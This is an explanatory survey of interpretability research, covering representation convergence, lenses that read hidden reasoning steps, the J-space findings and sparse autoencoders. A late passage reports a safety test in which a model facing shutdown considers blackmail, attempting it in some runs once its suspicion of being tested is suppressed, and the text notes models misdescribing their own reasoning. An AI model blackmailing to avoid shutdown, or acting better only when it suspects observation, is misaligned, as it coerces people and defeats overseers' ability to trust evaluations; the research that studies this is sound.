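Ordinary training does not directly reward a model for keeping its activations readable. It scores the model's output, so two networks that give the same answers get the same score even if one is far easier to interpret. Written reasoning starts out easier to read because the model first learned to write from human text.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to pass vectors forward before answering school mathematics problems, and scored only the final answer. The training signal mainly reached the first vector and faded for the later ones. Over time the vectors drifted away from the region that written reasoning steps occupy. But the model did no better than one that answered immediately, so the experiment isn't an example of effective reasoning in a form unlike written language. When the researchers also trained a decoder to recover each written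 step from the corresponding vector, the vectors kept more information and accuracy improved, so pressure towards readability didn't reduce performance, at least in this small model.

A language model's ordinary training also gives reasons to expect many familiar concepts inside it, though the pressure is indirect. Keeping track of the things people write about, such as countries, motives and the balance of an account, helps the model predict what they write. Its last layer must also turn whatever it has computed into words. These reasons apply less strongly to whatever a model learns later from trial and error, when it is rewarded for correct answers and no human text shows how to get them.

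A bolder argument holds that different minds develop similar concepts because they learn about the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like those shadows, and networks learn to represent the reality that produces them.

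Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network treats as similar, because comparing two networks number by number would mean little. Given 1,000 captioned photographs, for example, they would find the ten photographs whose activations in a vision model are closest to those of a lighthouse photograph, then the ten captions whose activations in a language model are closest to those of the lighthouse caption. If four of those captions belong to photographs on the first list, the lighthouse scores 0.4. The average score over all 1,000 items is the alignment of the two models. Two unrelated networks would score about 10/999, or 0.01.

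Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks had more similar internal representations. Language models that predicted text better were also more closely aligned with vision models, although many of the models compared had not been trained on the same kind of data. Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations can serve many tasks at once, and that larger networks are more likely to find them. They also cite earlier work in which networks' representations resembled brain recordings and human judgements of visual similarity. This resemblance to people matters because similarity among models wouldn't help a human reader if people's concepts were different. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is limited when senses carry different information, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

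*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Several popular measures compare how two networks arrange the whole set of inputs. For unrelated networks, these scores rise with the length of the activation relative to the number of examples, so bigger models look more alike by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. With 30 layers in one and 40 in the other, that makes 1,200 comparisons, and the best of them may score high by chance.

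To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples, so that the lighthouse photograph might be paired with a caption about soup, and recorded how high the scores still rose. When they used these scores as the baseline, convergence in the overall arrangement largely disappeared. The models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For example, two models may both place a harbour among the lighthouse's closest neighbours, but at different distances.

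The argument continued through the autumn. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) observes that the neighbour measures and the overall measures differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the overall trend may have vanished because of how Gröger and colleagues corrected for picking the best pair of layers, and that overall convergence is therefore an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar representations don't by themselves show that networks have found a single underlying reality.

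*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises the most awkward problem for anyone trying to follow a model's reasoning. Its experiments on language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters found that the models are similar mainly in how they take in a question, and much less in how they get from the question to an answer. Untrained networks scored higher than trained ones on one similarity measure, at 0.864 against 0.612, so much of the similarity may come from their shared design. A high score is therefore weak evidence of shared understanding, though the comparison doesn't show that trained models lack common concepts, since untrained networks have learned nothing that could make them differ.

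Agreement about neighbours would still help a reader. Someone who finds that an unknown activation lies close to those for harbours, ferries and lighthouses can make a good first guess at its meaning, but would know much less about what the model does with it next. Hewitt and colleagues also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become more capable than people. Captioned photographs are a poor test of that prediction because they show things people already understand well.

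### When two messages mean the same thing

A translation can be useful without being complete, but people need some way to tell a good one from a bad one. When Andreas and colleagues translated the messages their two cars exchanged at an intersection, they had no bilingual speakers and no examples of the same message in both languages. So they treated two messages as translations of each other if both led a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

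Let β(*z*, *x*) be the listener's belief after receiving message *z*, when the listener itself can see *x*. To calculate it, one takes how often a speaker sends *z* in each possible situation and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The mismatch between a vector *z* and a phrase *z*′ is then

*q*(*z*, *z*′) = average over situations of *D*( β(*z*, *x*) ‖ β(*z*′, *x*) )

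*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The average covers the situations in which a speaker would be likely to use the messages. The best translation of a vector is the phrase with the smallest *q*.

Suppose that after receiving a certain vector, a car should be 90% sure that the other car is entering the intersection. Suppose also that the phrase "going now" would make a listener 80% sure of this, and "waiting" only 10% sure. The mismatches for this one situation are

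"going now": 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04

"waiting": 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

So "going now" is the better translation, although it expresses slightly less certainty than the vector. A method that picked the phrase people use most often in the same situations might have chosen "ok", which is common but conveys almost no information. The belief criterion can select the right phrase even if people rarely use it.

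Andreas and colleagues deliberately chose translations that give people true beliefs about the system, even at some loss of performance. For example, a language might have only the words "few" and "many" (sides) to describe a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon. The listener must pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. "Many" is the accurate translation of "hexagon", but it also fits the octagon, so the listener can't tell which lever to pull. "Few" makes the listener think of the triangle and pull the correct lever. A translator judged only by results would therefore choose "few", even though it is false of the hexagon.

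They also proved a limit on this loss. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the mismatch is at most *D*, a listener who makes the best use of the translation loses at most √(2*D*) on average. For a mismatch of 0.04, the limit is about 0.28. For "hexagon" and "many", the mismatch is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the limit is about 1.18. That is more than the largest possible reward, so the guarantee is only useful when a close translation exists.

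The researchers tested the method on the driving game and on games about colours and pictures of birds. Online workers played nearly 400 rounds of the driving game and exchanged more than 2,000 messages, which supplied the human phrases. Most of the scoring used a simulated human listener that read a translated message and chose which of two situations the speaker was in. Its choices matched those of real people 83% of the time for colours and 77% for both birds and driving, so the results are only indirect evidence of what people would understand.

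In the colour game, the simulated listener did slightly better with translated network messages than with people's own descriptions. The network seems to have found a better way to tell colours apart, and ordinary words could still express it. In the driving game, the listener guessed correctly only 57% of the time with translated messages, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy was 77% with messages from human drivers, and networks reading their own vectors reached 85%. In replays of human games with the messages translated for the network, 67% of the drives succeeded, compared with 64% for translations picked at random.

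Part of this weakness arises because the method must choose from a fixed stock of phrases, even if none fits, and can't combine them to express something new. It also needs to know which situations are possible and how likely each one is. A driving game has a manageable set of positions and goals, but nobody can list the possible situations of a language model halfway through a proof. The vectors in the game were also messages from one player to another, whereas many parts of a language model use the same activation for different purposes, so there may be no single recipient whose beliefs define its meaning. Even a translation that produces the right beliefs tells a person only what a vector conveys, not how the network computed it.

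Even so, the criterion gives the claim "we can read this activation" a testable meaning that doesn't require a complete transcript. A translation should lead a person to roughly the same predictions that parts of the network compute from the original activation.

### Understanding something that stays partly opaque

Several philosophers deny that opacity prevents understanding. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that a model's complexity matters less than the evidence linking the model to its subject. A network that recognises skin cancer can help doctors understand the disease if independent research ties what it detects to the disease, even if they don't know how the network does its calculations. Beisbart describes similar positions on simulations. Johannes Lenhard holds that opaque simulations can provide a practical kind of understanding, Julie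 Jebeile argues that visualisations can help scientists use them to explain things, and Durán and Formanek argue that opaque simulations can still produce knowledge.

These replies are convincing for a scientist who uses a model to study something else. They help less when the goal is to understand the model itself. A doctor can learn about skin cancer from a network without knowing why it gave the wrong result for a particular patient. Lenhard's practical understanding comes closer to what people need to oversee a language model, because they may not have to follow every step to predict and change its behaviour. But they would still have no explanation when the model does something new.

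Pachocki compares the study of AI with neuroscience. He writes that researchers can discover "little mechanisms" inside a model, but that its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". He is describing the current state of the science and does not argue that it must stay this way.

The comparison also understates how much researchers can observe. David Bau, who studies the internal workings of neural networks at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists may need five years to look at a handful of neurons, while computer scientists can look at billions of signals in a few minutes. The difficulty for computer scientists is interpreting those signals.

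Neuroscience also gives a reason to doubt that complete data is enough for understanding. Biologists have mapped the entire nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that this map has not been enough to understand how the system works. However, the map mainly shows which cells connect to which. With a language model, researchers also have the exact strength of every connection and the activity of every unit, and they can rerun the same computation as often as they like with one number changed.

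## Can silent reasoning be read as a list of words?

The simplest way to interpret an activation is to convert it into words from the model's vocabulary. Researchers do this with a lens, a fixed calculation that takes the activation at one layer and one text position and returns a ranked list of tokens. On the Mount Fuji question, a good lens should rank "Japan" near the top in the middle layers, even though the model never writes the word.

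### Three lenses

A model normally uses its unembedding, the calculation that scores every token, only after the last layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies it to an earlier layer *l*:

logit lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax( *W* norm(*h*ₗ) )

Here *W* is the unembedding, norm rescales the residual stream *h*ₗ to a standard size, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The first token on the list is the one the model would give the highest probability if the remaining layers added nothing.

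*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows the logit lens's results for Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the lens returned possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29. The lens works poorly on early layers because the layers change which directions stand for what, as well as adding facts to the stream, and *W* fits the directions of the last layer.

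The tuned lens, from a 2023 paper by Belrose and colleagues, first learns a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax( *W* norm(*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ) )

The matrix *A*ₗ remixes the numbers in the activation, and *b*ₗ adds a fixed amount to each. Training adjusts both to make the lens's output match the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the answer early, which is a drawback for seeing the intermediate steps. On a two-step question with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", it returned "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards.

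That comparison comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and in July 2026 they introduced a third method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens:

J-lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax( *W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ) )

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*), over many prompts and all positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

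The fraction is a table of slopes, called a Jacobian. Each slope measures how much one number in the final residual stream at position *t*′ changes per tiny change in one number at layer *l*, position *t*. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the table has 4,096 rows and as many columns. Because *t*′ runs from the current position to the end of the text, the lens includes effects on words that the model might produce later. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the tables over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each.

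The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. Suppose nudging an activation in some direction by 0.01 raises the score for "spider" by 0.03 in one passage and by 0.01 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, so their average is 2. If the same nudge in a different direction raises the score by 0.03 in one passage and lowers it by 0.03 in the other, the average is zero and the lens does not detect the effect. A later analysis, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), confirms that the lens gives more weight to directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts.

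Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request. His *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains why slopes work better here than a trained correction. A trained correction learns what usually follows from a concept, including things the model hasn't computed yet. A slope measures the effect of a nudge too small to set off that further computation, so it reflects only what the activation contains now. On the spider prompt, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of Gemma, several layers before the logit lens showed the word at all. At layer 25, the J-lens moved on to "legs" and "claws".

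Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts whose hidden step they already knew. The J-lens ranked that step higher than the other two lenses did in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and for associations. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which the researchers consider an advantage because a lens that predicts the answer tends to hide the steps before it. The J-lens also needs little data, since it beat the other lenses when fitted on as few as ten prompts.

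### The J-space

The J-lens gives each token its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. Adding that vector to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so enough of these vectors could rebuild almost any activation, and saying that one can do so would mean little. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as the set of points that one can build from at most *k* J-lens vectors, with no negative amounts:

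*h* ≈ *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*v*ₖ, with every *c* ≥ 0 and *k* usually 25 or less

They chose a limit of 25 J-lens vectors because, for a typical middle-layer activation, adding another improves the match no more than adding a random direction does. The closest match within this limit is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is everything the word list leaves out.

The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance of the activations, a measure of how much they differ from one another. This percentage doesn't measure how much of the model's reasoning the J-space carries. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that a direction the lens selects can account for an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance, so researchers have to change the contents of the J-space to find out how much they matter.

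Twenty-five active vectors aren't 25 separate thoughts either. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists of 80 words and checked after each comma which of them ranked in the top 25. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had already read appeared across all the middle layers combined, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including animals the model hadn't read yet. A person who sees "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in the readout should therefore probably read them as one idea. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) similarly suggest that many of the words are facets of a single object or scene. They also consider the method an important step in reading what a model represents but doesn't say.

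Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a workspace, after a theory of how information becomes consciously accessible in the brain, but take no position on whether models have experiences. The comparison is useful for interpreting activations because it leads to the testable prediction that many parts of the network should use the same small set of contents for different tasks.

### What the model reports and what it holds in mind

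In the first test, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". Since they had built the lens from effects on output, some agreement was to be expected. They then exchanged "Soccer" for "Rugby" inside the activation:

*h*_new = *h* + *V*(*c*′ − *c*)

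*V* holds the two J-lens vectors side by side, *c* is the amount of each in the activation, and *c*′ is the same two amounts in reverse order. If the activation contained 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby", it now contains 1 of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby", and the rest of the activation stays the same. The model then reported that it had thought of rugby. Across fourteen categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

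In another test, the researchers planted a concept that the model had no reason to mention. They told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, added a vector (for example, the one for "lightning") while it read the question, and asked what it had detected. Across 100 such concepts, the model named the planted one in most trials. It didn't say the word earlier in its reply, so the vector had made the concept available to report without forcing the model to say it.

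The J-lens also shows content unrelated to the text the model is writing. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it wrote only the numbers. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which track progress through the count, and "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness". In a more controlled version, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Neither number appeared in the prompt or the copied sentence.

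The target concept almost never appeared when the model was given no instruction, but it appeared in a substantial share of trials when the model was told to concentrate on it. Merely mentioning the concept in the prompt worked nearly as well, so this is limited evidence of deliberate control. When the model was told not to think about the concept, it appeared about as often as when the prompt merely mentioned it. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often than a mention did, so the model does have some control. The mental arithmetic is more informative for anyone trying to follow silent reasoning, because the model had to calculate "nine".

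### Changing a step that the model never wrote

A word in the readout could be a by-product of reasoning that takes place elsewhere. To check, Gurnee and colleagues used questions with a hidden step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the readout changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping in a random word from the same category produced the answer matching that word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

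The researchers found that swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". If the "spider" vector worked only because it contains a trace of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Nanda finds this evidence persuasive, but when he reproduced the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so a trace of the answer may explain the result for a few questions.

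To find out whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation, the researchers derived a vector for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations. They then split the vector into its J-space component and the remainder. The component held only 6 to 7% of the variance in the naming task and 10 to 15% in the two-step questions, but it had most of the effect:

| What the researchers swapped | Naming task: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer came first |
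|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that when the remainder did change the answer, this was mostly because later layers copied the change into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this copying, the effect nearly vanished.

Some examples contain more than one step. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42 in later layers, and 49 only near the end. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "night", the lens showed "fight" before Sonnet 4.5 began the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

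If different parts of the network read the same contents, one swap should also work for many questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to fit China. However, across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and most failures occurred where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap. Anyone planning a swap can therefore check the readout first and be more confident that it will work if the original concept appears strongly.

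### What still works without the J-space

The model also uses information without drawing on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages that never named the language they were written in, and swapped that language for another in the J-space. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during all these tasks, so its presence there didn't show that the model was using it.

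In another experiment, the lens missed a count that the model had. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line's length instead, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered "46". The same replacement then changed its answer to "65".

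The researchers also deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors from the J-space at every position, over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance was almost unaffected on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. Summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates the intervention as deleting the J-space entirely, since about 25 vectors are typically active.

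The deletion hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold information that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. If so, the J-lens is most useful for reasoning that the chain of thought leaves out.

### Reproductions and critics

Nanda reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and calls the evidence for a store of intermediate results compelling. He is less sure about the finer claims about its structure and suspects some may not hold for other models. *JLence*, a reproduction one person made on a Mac from a blog post's description of the method, without Anthropic's code, covers four open models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. It reproduced five of six main findings. For example, when Gemma 2 9B was asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the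 J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens didn't rank "Paris" first until layer 31.

The sixth finding, that the J-space matters for some tasks and not for others, did not reproduce. Swapping Spanish for French made these smaller models continue the passage in French as well. On Gemma 2 9B, removing J-space directions lowered multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 31.8%. Replacing "France" with "China" also led Gemma to give Beijing as the capital of Germany, so the change affected European countries in general.

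*JLence* proposes that selectivity emerges only in larger models. The difference in method may also have contributed, because the Gemma experiment removed the same 40 directions everywhere, whereas Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors most active at each position. Until someone runs their method on a large open model, the evidence for selectivity comes mainly from Claude models, whose weights outsiders can't examine.

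A more negative report, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, comes from a self-described beginner who compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two small models from 2019. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of one and at 22 of 23 layers of the other. But the main test was how well each lens predicts the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worst at that. Its failure to predict the following few tokens is stronger evidence against it, since it is supposed to capture what a model may produce later. Neither test measured whether the lens can find a hidden step, and models this small may take few such steps. For anyone reading a word list, the report includes a useful warning that a lens can score well by favouring common tokens such as commas, whatever the activation contains.

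*Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter article, describes two objections from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. He questions how new the lens is, because the logit lens already finds much of the same content, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. He also objects that Anthropic's own code shows no clear division into early, middle and late layers on open models. Gurnee and colleagues described such a division in Claude, with the useful readings between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, but noted that the boundaries are more gradual in some models.

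The evidence from open models is mixed. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a broad difference between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, while *JLence* finds three zones in Gemma 2 9B using a different measure. The objection weakens the comparison with the brain more than it weakens the lens, because the swaps change answers whether or not the layers form three distinct groups. But the readable layers may be in different places in different models.

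### What a word list leaves out

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens returns mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens fails to detect it. One experiment suggests that something in the model itself changes at about that depth. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and measured the activations without using the lens. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it matched one country or the other. This result doesn't rule out content in the early layers that the model could put into words.

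Even in the middle layers, some word lists make no sense, and the researchers haven't measured how often this happens. Noise in the averages may be part of the cause. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the signal is concentrated in certain pairs of text positions and proposes leaving out the other pairs.

Another cause is that the J-lens has one vector per token, while many concepts need several tokens. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so a reader has to guess the rest. To address this, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens with vectors for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that lead up to it, and the researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. On 126 questions whose hidden step was one to four tokens long, the template lens did about equally well at every length, while the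 J-lens did much worse on longer words. However, the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, although someone who read these words as a plan would have predicted it. The words fit a model that is considering blackmail as well as they fit one that recognises the temptation and will refuse. Methods that describe an activation in whole sentences can express such differences, but they require more compute and carry a greater risk of confabulation.

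The list was more useful for deciding what to change. It also contained "fake" and "fictional", so the researchers removed the vectors for these and related words. The model now wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. Suspecting a test was therefore one reason it had behaved well, though it still refused in most runs.

The most serious gap for oversight is the processing that bypasses the J-space, such as the character count. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space, and they warn that a harmful behaviour could become so practised that it no longer uses it. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false alarms, and he recommends it mainly as a source of hypotheses to test. He adds that it finds the intermediate results a model stores, such as "spider" or 21, but shows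 little about how the layers compute them.

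## Can the computation be broken into parts that people can name?

To explain how a model's layers arrive at "spider" and get from there to 8, researchers need to know the computation's parts and how they affect one another. Neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, were the natural candidates, but many are hard to name because they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

The usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to unrelated things is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a network representing more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together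 mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who watched only neuron 1 would see it respond to both cats and chairs, which seem unrelated.

### Splitting an activation into features

To find these directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries in a long list of features. It works in two steps:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

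*ĥ* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

The upper line calculates how strongly each feature is present in the activation *h*. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature can be entirely absent. The lower line multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to make a copy, *ĥ*. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* to minimise

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

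The squared term is the copying error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature cost something. Suppose λ is 0.1, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation at "Fuji" from "Japan" at strength 4, "mountain" at 3 and "tourist sight" at 2, with an error of 1. The loss is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9. Adding another feature at strength 2 might cut the error to 0.9, but the loss would rise to 0.9 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.0, so training favours the shorter list. A larger λ gives shorter lists and worse copies. (Designers also have to control the length of each direction, or the autoencoder could dodge the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.)

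The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts, so each feature starts as an unnamed direction. To label one, a researcher collects the passages in which it is strongest and looks for what they have in common. OpenAI automated this for neurons in 2023. One model proposed a label from the examples, and a model given the label but not the examples then predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of other passages. Labels scored higher when the predictions were closer to the real values.

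In 2023, researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

### Linking features into an account of one answer

A list of features describes what an activation contains at one point. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) follows a computation from point to point using transcoders, which are related to autoencoders. A transcoder reads the residual stream and predicts what an MLP will add to it, rather than copying its input as an autoencoder does, so its features can replace the MLP's neurons. In the paper's cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

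The version for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Replacing a model's MLPs with such features gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was at least 80% confident.

The replacement agrees with the original model only half the time, which is too little to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add an error term wherever its numbers differ from the original's, and they copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

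From this they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the size

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*ₛ is the strength of the source, and *w* is the weight of its connection to the target. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has strength 5 and a connection of 0.6 to "Texas", and a "state" feature has strength 2 and a connection of 0.5. The edges are 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 2 × 0.5 = 1, so "Texas" receives 4 in total, three quarters of it from "Dallas". The effects can be added because the researchers have frozen everything between the source and target that would make them interact.

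About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges usually remain, so a researcher groups nodes with related meanings by hand.

### Austin and 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features activate features for saying "Austin". The model also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin",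 which works alongside this two-step route.

To test this account, the researchers changed the features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes required activating the new features more strongly, which suggests that such places fit this circuit less naturally.

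A swap in the J-space can also replace one hidden step with another. In addition, the graph shows how the model arrives at Texas and which separate group then produces its capital, so a person can predict what will happen when either part fails.

The other example is "36+59". A person would probably add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and add the tens. Haiku instead follows two paths at once. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

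When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. They also traced how it computed the answer in that conversation and found the same two paths. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the description and the computation differ because Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the circuits that do the adding formed through a separate process during training. A model can therefore give a false account of its own silent reasoning without intending to mislead.

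The addition features also explain behaviour in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998. They still don't know how the model recognises that a citation requires addition.

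### The cost of a graph and what it leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. According to Anthropic's announcement of the research, analyzing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. Training the transcoder is also expensive, but it only has to be done once per model.

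Each graph explains one token. At three hours each, tracing every token of a 100-token answer would take 300 hours. Nobody would do that, since most tokens in an answer are uninteresting, but someone has to decide which ones matter before starting. The method is better suited to investigating a known puzzle than to watching a model at work. (Researchers have since also used attribution graphs to check another model's prose description of an activation.)

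The largest gap is in explaining attention. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns and hold them fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Even for a simple prompt, such as one asking Haiku for the opposite of "small", this can leave out an important link, because the step from "antonym" to "large" seems to work mainly by changing where the model attends. The graphs also contain error terms, which record how much the features fail to explain but have no interpretation themselves.

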